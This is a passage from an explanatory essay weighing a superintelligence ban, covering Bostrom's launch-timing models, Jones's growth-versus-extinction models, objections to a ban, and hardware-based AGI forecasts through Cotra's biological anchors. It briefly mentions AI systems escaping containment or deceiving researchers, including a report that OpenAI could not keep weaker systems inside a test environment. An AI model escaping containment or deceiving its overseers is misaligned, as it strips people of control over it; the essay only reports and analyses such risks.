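Assuming that all deaths would end is generous, since people would still have to test the treatments, manufacture them and get them to poor countries. But even if the rollout were slow, a year's delay would push back every stage by a year, so the total loss would still be close to one year's deaths. The estimate depends more on what would happen without superintelligence. If the narrower AI that a ban permits helped doctors prevent half of those deaths anyway, only the other half would result from the ban.

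The break-even falls when the risk is high because some of the people who die during the delay would otherwise have died in the catastrophe. It also falls if one counts years of life instead of lives, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children. If new medicine gave everyone ten more years on top of an average of 40 remaining, a one-year delay would mean losing 600 million years of life, compared with 410 billion for extinction.

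None of this says how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that.

### If future generations count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers the same trade-off but includes everyone who might ever live. Very advanced technology could support an enormous population across the reachable universe, so each year of delay means that a vast number of happy lives are never lived. Bostrom still concluded that utilitarians should maximise the chance that this future happens at all, and care much less about when it begins.

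If the future would last a billion years and each year would be equally valuable, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

But waiting is also dangerous, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs such dangers against the risk from AI. In that model, waiting is worthwhile only while AI safety improves faster than the other dangers accumulate. If those dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. That is much less than 0.7, but Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

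This view also implies that a permanent ban would lose nearly as much as extinction would, if people need superintelligence to spread beyond Earth. Someone who gives great weight to future generations should therefore tolerate a very long ban but worry a lot about whether it can ever end.

### If only people now alive count

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves future generations out of his count. He claims only that this moral view deserves some weight, not that it is the correct one. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a dangerous operation for a patient with heart disease, who might die during surgery but will certainly die without it.

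His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live about 1,400 years on average before dying from an accident or another remaining cause. Launching would then raise life expectancy if the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%, the point at which (1 − risk) × 1,400 equals about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

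Few people propose waiting forever, so a second model asks how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *p*₀ the risk of extinction from launching today. Safety research shrinks that risk at a continuous rate *r*. The expected years of life remaining, if the launch happens after *t* years, are

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m*₁.

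The first term covers the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that the launch goes well and the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately, if the number in square brackets is 1 or less. For example, with a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105 and the bracket comes to 1.07, so the best wait is about eight months.

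| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When safety research barely progresses, waiting achieves little, so launching is the better choice in the model even at a 50% risk. When the research is very fast, a short wait is enough. A long wait makes sense only if research progresses at a moderate speed and the initial risk is high.

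These numbers probably make waiting look worse than it is. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year matches an average of 40 remaining years, but the current rate is only 0.73%, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The current rate is the better guide for a delay of a few years, and using it in the formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to nearly 12 years. That is too long, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best wait would still be several years.

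The results also depend heavily on values that have nothing to do with AI. With a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If each future year is valued 3% less than the one before, the best choice becomes a 29-year wait. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. Adding a mild aversion to gambling with one's life makes the best wait 4.4 years.

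Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and the best pause after it arrives is about nine months if the initial risk is 20% and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If society could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best strategy in the model would often be to get there quickly and then pause, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds imperfect safety tests, it no longer makes sense to fix a launch date in advance. In the same scenario, waiting for test results lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

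A ban on developing superintelligence is almost the reverse of the plan to hurry and then pause, because it stops the work before there is a finished system to study. That plan requires developers to keep a finished AGI contained while they examine it, and supporters of a ban doubt they can. In July 2026, OpenAI could not keep much weaker systems inside a test environment. The plan also assumes a burst of safety progress, and no experiment supports the numbers he gives for it.

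### What the replies dispute

Much of the criticism concerns what the model counts. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong that people care about more than their own years of life, and that they also want their children to live happy lives and don't want the world to end. Another commenter noted that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

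Bostrom replied in the thread under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours hurrying. He also argued that governments behave more as if they served their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He is right about governments, but people can give future generations less weight and still think extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Even a modest concern for future generations lengthens the wait. One commenter modified the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth a year, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years.

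Other commenters objected to the alternatives he compared. Longevity research might extend lives without superintelligence, and he agreed that progress there would justify a longer wait. Some misaligned or badly governed systems might also produce lives worse than death, which a count of years does not capture. The figure of 1,400 years, which also looks arbitrary, matters less than critics suppose. Raising it to a million years shortens the eight-month wait only to about five months, though it raises the 97% cutoff to nearly 100%.

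Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration, despite its disclaimers, including one that it does not support any particular policy. Clark (2026), an Anthropic cofounder, summarised the paper's message in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, as "so we should go for it", though he added that a pause near the end might make sense. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, also read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

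### What faster growth is worth

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction that would justify. In his first model, advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

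Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. In the model, it is therefore best to start, and to stop once people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

How soon they get there depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5 and society should never start. Jones stresses that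 he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

His second model is closer to the decision about a ban. Society either adopts AI and takes a single risk of extinction, or never adopts it. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
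|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a person's life. With γ at 2 or 3, people soon get close to that limit, so even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth does. For example, someone with a comfortable home would gain little from owning ten, so the extra homes wouldn't justify much risk of death. This limit does not apply to the benefit of living longer, so longer lives justify a much larger risk.

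If we provisionally treat the 10% median from the latest AI Impacts survey as a probability of extinction, then with γ at 2 or 3, no amount of wealth would justify that risk, but halving the death rate would. The economic argument against a ban therefore depends mostly on medical advances that need superintelligence. If the narrower AI that a ban permits could halve the death rate, the first two columns would apply instead, and by those figures a ban is the better choice even at a risk of 8%.

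Giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff if AI only raises consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff above 90%, because longer lives benefit every later generation too. That result comes from a utilitarian model that adds up welfare across a growing population, and people who reject that way of counting can ignore it. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the first is worse and would accept less risk than the table suggests.

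The model leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer, but Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), includes it. In August 2025 Houlden reported a mistake in the code that had calculated the best pauses. With the corrected code, some pauses are worthwhile. The mistake is a good reason not to base a law on any one of these models.

### Whether a ban would make things worse

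All these calculations assume that a delay works as intended. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. One is that rivals keep developing AI, which is an enforcement problem. He gives no probabilities, and one LessWrong user replied that the list was mostly "strawmen". Four of his objections deserve an answer.

A ban on large training runs might lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. If companies keep making better chips and researchers keep finding better methods during the ban, it will become easier to build a dangerous system. Suppose these improvements together triple the effective computing power that a given training budget buys each year. After five years, the first laboratory to resume could train a system with 243 times the effective computing power of the last one trained before the ban, on the same budget. People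 would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. In the worst case, the ban would last until superintelligence could run on a home computer, and then nobody could enforce it.

Supporters can reply that the ban should cover the accumulation too. Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms as well as training. Governments could also let developers resume in small steps. Chip makers might invest less if nobody could legally use their products to build superintelligence, although demand from ordinary AI would continue. The objection is strong against a pause that only stops training, such as the one the 2023 letter asked for, but much weaker against a treaty that limits chips and research, if countries comply.

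A ban would deny safety researchers access to more advanced models, an objection Belrose raised to pausing. How much they would lose depends on where the ban sets its limit, since they could still study everything below it. The loss is large in Bostrom's analysis because he assumes that researchers with a finished AGI could cut the remaining risk by nearly half in 16 months, compared with 5% a year before AGI is finished in some of his scenarios. Supporters of a ban can answer that access to a system is useful only if it cannot escape or deceive the people studying it. Their argument is stronger until someone shows that developers can contain such a system.

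A temporary ban might also become permanent, because people often postpone an unpleasant step each time it comes due. The officials deciding when to lift a ban would rarely be very old or very ill, so they would personally lose little by waiting another decade, and the same would be true of their successors. If the ban were global and well enforced, people could not see the benefits of superintelligence in another country. On Bostrom's assumptions, each percentage point of probability that the ban never ends offsets the benefit of cutting extinction risk by almost one percentage point. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, it offsets the benefit of cutting that risk by a third of a point.

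But unlike extinction, a ban is reversible, since a later government can repeal it. A ban that lasted a century would be a disaster for people now alive who could have been saved, but would do later generations very little harm. Competition would also put pressure on any ban, and Bostrom himself thinks it would probably prevent endless delay unless a single developer or an international body controls the timing. Clear conditions for ending the ban would further reduce the danger of it lasting forever. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions, but one of them, "strong public buy-in", is so vague that a government could say indefinitely that the public isn't ready.

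Scher and colleagues admit that governments might abuse the powers they need to enforce a ban, but think that carrying on without one is worse. That comparison helps their case only if the ban also stops military development. If it exempts national security, the most dangerous work might move into military programmes with less outside scrutiny, and the public could face both government surveillance and superintelligence.

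Fixing all of these problems at once is hard. Preventing a sudden jump requires control over chips and research, including research that needs little more than a few clever people and a computer. Control that thorough is easier to abuse and, if it covers the whole world, harder to end. Bostrom prefers a pause by the leading developer, partly because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. At present, though, the leader is only a few months ahead, and the best delay under his own formula is often years long.

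## Estimating arrival from computer hardware

Legislators who want a ban in force before anyone builds superintelligence need some idea of how long they have. The oldest way to estimate this treats the human brain as a computer. A forecaster estimates how many operations the brain performs per second, then extrapolates the past growth of computing power to find the year when machines will match the brain. Researchers have used this method since the 1970s, so many of the dates they predicted have already passed.

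The method estimates when computers will have human-level hardware, so it is more useful for predicting AGI than superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, expected superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, partly because of the feedback Good had described. He added that faster chips alone would make a human-level system think faster, and that developers could copy a skill from one system to another instead of teaching it again.

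### How fast a brain computes

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, chose it because scientists understand it better than most of the brain and because robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Moravec assumed that the retina processes about ten images per second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer that replaced the retina would need

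10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

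Moravec's estimate rose each time he revised it. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in the 1970s he compared switching events in brains and computers and got 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. He later scaled up by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴.

His predicted dates also moved later. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay from 1978, he thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040. The dates changed mainly because of cost. His early predictions assumed a national effort like the Apollo programme, but by 1998 he thought nobody would use a $20 million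 supercomputer to do the work of one person. He expected human-level machines to make economic sense only once computing power equal to a brain's cost about $1,000.

AI researchers' own computers ran at about 5 × 10⁸ instructions per second in 1998, so they had to become 200,000 times faster, or double in speed 17.6 times. That would take until about 2016 if speed doubled every year, or 2024 if it doubled every 18 months. Moravec expected suitable machines in the 2020s.

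Bostrom counted signals between neurons instead. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each (connections with other neurons), 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second and treated as an upper bound. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower bound because large groups of neurons often fire together, which may make much of this activity redundant. The fastest computer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Assuming that speed doubles every 12 to 18 months, he calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to use such machines.

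Kurzweil made a similar estimate, assuming 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second on each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. According to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay written partly as invented dialogue, Kurzweil predicted that a computer of that speed would cost $1,000 in 2023.

The most careful estimate comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds AI safety research. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) gave most weight to a count of the signals passing through the brain's synapses. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Simple models of how one signal affects the next neuron take about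 1 FLOP, and he allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This differs from Bostrom's figure mostly because Bostrom assumed a firing rate at least a hundred times higher.

Carlsmith also redid the retina calculation. The retina does much more than detect edges and motion; for example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from them gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. He treated this as only weak evidence that his main range is too low, because those networks may well use far more computation than the task requires.

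The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the most operations the brain can perform per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with the right software, is more likely than not to be enough to do everything a brain does, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is less than 10%.

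An estimate of how much computing power is enough does not show the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many would be enough for a new one, though a better engineer might need fewer.

### What an error costs in years

Estimates that range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ may seem too vague to use, but exponential growth makes up for large errors. If computing power doubles every *T* years, an estimate that is too low by a factor *F* delays the date by

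delay = *T* × log₂ *F*.

An error of a thousandfold is about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 3 years | Doubling every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 10 years | 33 years |
| 1,000 | 15 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 20 years | 40 years | 133 years |
| 1,000,000 | 30 years | 60 years | 199 years |

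The doubling time therefore matters more than the neuroscience. At an 18-month doubling, even a millionfold error costs only 30 years.

The same formula shows which assumptions are needed for a coherent case that slow hardware will hold AGI back for decades. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use for training. If AGI has to run on one such chip, and Carlsmith's central figure is a thousand times too low, then AGI is 15 to 30 years away, assuming chips keep doubling in speed every 18 months to three years.

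A case for "nearly a century" is harder to make. If chips double in speed every three years, they will be about 3 billion times faster in 95 years. For hardware to be the obstacle until then, the brain would have to perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations per second, hundreds of times more than its energy supply allows under the assumption above. If chips double in speed only every ten years, they will be about 700 times faster in 95 years, and the brain would have to perform about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. So chip progress would have to slow drastically for generations, and the brain would have to be somewhat faster than the top of Carlsmith's range.

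A developer can use many chips at once, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Somebody who expects AGI to take a century therefore needs a reason other than hardware speed.

### Whether more hardware is enough

Software is the most obvious thing that could be missing, since a fast computer does nothing useful without a program. Moravec recalled that in the 1970s John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, or, as he joked, "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* that human skill depends on having a body and on a feel for situations that nobody can write down as rules, so a machine that follows rules faster would get no closer to it. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, argued in a 2000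 essay that software does not improve the way hardware does. He said that programs become bloated and brittle as they grow, and waste the power of better chips.

If they were right, growth in computing power could not be used to estimate a date. Moravec answered that AI researchers had hardly had a chance to use better hardware. From 1960 to 1990, their budgets shrank about as fast as computers became cheaper, so they kept working with machines that ran at about a million instructions per second. When their machines became faster in the 1990s, their programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances. Faster machines could also learn from examples the details that programmers had to write by hand on slow ones.

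Bostrom and Moravec were right that learning could replace much of the programming, but Bostrom picked the wrong method. He expected the software to come from neuroscience, and guessed that researchers would know enough about the brain's learning rules by about 2012. He was sceptical of backpropagation, which trains a neural network by tracing its errors backwards through the network, because it worked badly on networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train their largest models. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. Dreyfus's argument applies to machines that follow rules written by people, but modern systems mostly learn their own.

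A weaker form of the software objection holds. People still had to invent better network designs and training methods, and nobody can predict inventions from trends in chip speed. Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, but researchers needed many more years to work out what software to run on them.

Others objected that chips would soon stop improving. Moravec wrote that experienced engineers had predicted this in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about three micrometres wide, and that major newspapers repeated it in 1996. Laboratories already had solutions in the 1970s, and the industry paid to develop them once it needed them. Bostrom was more cautious. He expected silicon technology to reach its physical limit around 2007 and would not rely on past trends beyond about 2012. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*,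 expected the doubling to continue for many decades because engineers could stack circuits in thousands of layers.

Individual processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s. Chip makers responded by using many processors side by side, which suits neural networks because most of their arithmetic can happen in parallel. Bostrom had recommended in 2000 that forecasters measure computing power per dollar instead of the speed of a single processor, and by that measure progress continued. Growth may not continue, because physical limits exist, but the sceptics' repeated false alarms suggest that nobody should plan a law around a slowdown before it happens.

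Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that operations per second are the wrong thing to compare. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that comparing power is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that we fail to notice only because we know so little about computation. For instance, a neuron typically fires at most about 200 times per second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can perform billions of steps per second one after another. AGI might need far more or far less computation than the brain uses, depending on the designer's skill.

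Moravec and Bostrom both assumed that computers would still have about one byte of memory for each operation per second, as they had throughout their history. Moravec estimated that the brain stores about 10¹⁴ bytes. An H100 is roughly ten times as fast as his estimate for the brain, but it has about 8 × 10¹⁰ bytes of memory, so it would take about 1,250 of them to match the brain's memory.

### The forecasts against events

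Enough time has passed to compare the hardware forecasts with what engineers built.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer performs 10¹³ operations per second (Moravec, writing in 1988) | About 2010 | Early 2000s |
| Supercomputer performs 10¹⁴ (Bostrom's lower bound) | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Supercomputer performs 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper bound) | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
| $1,000 computer performs 2 × 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | 2023 | Not yet |
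| $1,000 computer performs 10¹⁴ (Moravec, writing in 1998) | Before 2030 | Roughly on course |

Bostrom predicted hardware growth most accurately. His later paper *When Machines Outsmart Humans* predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach his upper bound before 2019. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, did so in June 2018, at about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Between the end of 1997 and that date, the speed of the fastest supercomputer doubled about every 15 months, almost exactly in the middle of the range he had assumed. Some of that growth came from bigger budgets. The US government ordered a leading machine for $94 million in the late 1990s, while Japan's Fugaku, which reached 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, cost about $1 billion.

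Kurzweil's predicted date was wrong because he was too optimistic about the price of computing. By Carlsmith's figures, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Computing would have had to become 2,000 times cheaper in three years to meet Kurzweil's date. Moravec's target needed only a tenfold improvement in ten years.

These forecasts predicted hardware well but were little help in predicting when anyone would build AGI. When IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005, Bostrom added a postscript to his paper saying that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he added that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. Anyone who assumed AGI would appear as soon as a supercomputer matched the brain would have been wrong by decades, or at least by many years on the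 minority view that AGI already exists.

One explanation is that the early forecasters compared the wrong two quantities. They asked when a computer could run a brain, but a newborn's brain can't do much either. It has to learn first, and a neural network has to go through training. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, then over its first 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, it performs

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

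OpenAI used roughly 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, a tenth of the computation in such a lifetime. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 lifetimes. Across Carlsmith's full range of estimates for the brain, a lifetime takes between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP.

This comparison looks much better than the older one. AI systems that could hold a conversation, write software and pass professional exams appeared around the time developers could afford a lifetime's worth of computation. But this is only one coincidence, within a range that spans a factor of 10,000. GPT-4 had also read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime, and still could not do many things an ordinary office worker can. A lifetime of computation was apparently enough for broad ability, but it was not enough for AGI with the methods of 2023.

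### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the most elaborate version of the method around the cost of training. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. This differs from both AGI and superintelligence, although a system would probably need to be close to AGI to have that effect. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much computation the training would take:

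- **Lifetime.** Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs while a child grows up, which is the calculation above.
- **Evolution.** Training takes as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed, around 10⁴¹ FLOP.
- **Neural network.** Developers train a model about as large as the brain with the methods of 2020. The cost depends on how long the model has to work on each example before anyone can tell whether it did well.
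- **Genome.** The model has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, but it needs long examples to learn from.

The compute needed for training depends heavily on how long each example lasts. Suppose a model runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs 10¹³ examples, a number Yudkowsky uses in describing her approach. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP. If each lasts a day, it takes nearly 10³³, and if each lasts a year, about 3 × 10³⁵. A model can learn to predict the next word from very short examples, but nobody knows whether it can learn to run a company that way or would have to see how its decisions turn out months later.

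Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. The weights added up to 90%, and she kept the other 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. She then estimated how quickly chips would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required. The model's output is the year in which somebody could afford the training run, and carrying out the run would take additional time.

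According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was about 2050. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. AI had advanced faster than she expected, she had come to think that training on short examples might be enough, and she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She also named reasons it might take longer, including regulation and the huge investments developers would need.

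### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies

Yudkowsky argued that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Because knowledge mostly accumulates, AGI requires less computation over time, so an estimate based on 2020 methods will probably be too high. He compared this with an earlier calculation based on evolution, which came to about 10⁴³ operations. He argued that this figure was certain to be too high because engineers would not choose a method as wasteful as natural selection.

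Yudkowsky also tested her assumption that better algorithms halve the required computation every two to three years. Over the 15 years to 2021, that would be a reduction of about 50-fold. It would mean that researchers could have matched any AI system of 2021 using the techniques of 2006 and 50 times as much computing power. He thought this absurd, because researchers in 2006 were only just learning how to train networks with more than a few layers.

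He was also suspicious of the date itself. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put AI 30 years in the future, and in 2020 Cotra's median was 2050. Kurzweil's forecast also fits the joke, since in about 2000 he predicted AGI for the late 2020s. But when Cotra revised her median in 2022, she moved it to 2040, only 18 years away, instead of the 2052 that Platt's rule implied.

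Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions that the report explicitly does not make about how people will develop transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. He reasoned that if developers could reach transformative AI by sheer computing power by the 2050s, it is unlikely to take much longer, and a cleverer method could bring it sooner.

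On that reading, the two sides are closer than their tone suggests, because both thought better methods could bring the date forward. They disagreed about whether the calculation is informative at all, and Yudkowsky thought it made people worse at guessing. He pointed out that people had said powered flight and nuclear weapons were 50 years away when they were two years away.

### How the anchors have fared

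By 2026, Cotra's model had clearly worked better than Yudkowsky predicted, but her date was probably much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing that AI would keep improving mainly because developers used more computation. Her forecasts of prices and spending were also close. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected has not arrived. The largest change since 2020 came around 2024, when developers began giving models more time to reason before answering, but Alexander does not think this counts as a new paradigm.

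The biggest error was in the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra had assumed that they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Alexander cites a 2025 review by John Crox that found they had become about 3 times as efficient. Because of this and some smaller errors, Cotra expected "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold per year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. If AGI required 10 billion times the effective compute of 2020, developers would reach that amount in 2038 at the slower rate and before 2030 at the faster one.

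Cotra had written that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. She took it mostly from a study of programs that classify images, in which the computation required for a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months. She then slowed the rate because she thought progress on such a narrow task would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Without that adjustment, her estimate would have been a gain of about 1.7 times per year, still far below 3. The study measured progress on an easy problem, where researchers had already found most of the improvements, while progress at the frontier was much faster. Yudkowsky had identified the right weakness when he tested her model against the history of the field.

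Her choice of anchors mattered much less. The highest and lowest roughly cancelled out, and Alexander says the estimates barely change if one keeps only the anchor based on a brain-sized model that learns from examples lasting hours or days. He admits this might have been luck.

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended the model to let AI systems speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *Takeoff speeds update* reran his model with Epoch AI's measurements, which showed effective compute growing about 12-fold per year. The rerun predicted that AI would be able to automate the whole economy by around 2030. Its most aggressive scenario put full automation in 2026, which is almost certainly wrong. The central date's agreement with many current forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has verified how much computation full automation would take,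 and more accurate growth rates cannot correct an error in that number.

Legislators considering a ban should not count on a shortage of computing power to hold AGI back for most of this century, because by most estimates developers already have more than they would need to match the brain's computation. Legislators should also not expect hardware trends to give them a precise warning. If AGI now depends mainly on a better training method, somebody could discover it in a single month and try it on chips companies have already installed.

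## Estimating arrival from measured progress and expert forecasts

Most forecasters now start from AI's measured progress rather than from the brain. They measure how difficult a task AI systems can complete, extend the trend, and debate what might change it. Others survey large groups of people about when they expect human-level AI. Both methods use much more recent evidence than Moravec and Cotra had, but their estimates still range from next year to the next century.

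### How METR measures a time horizon

The most quoted trend comes from METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because ordinary test scores are a poor guide to what a model can do at work.

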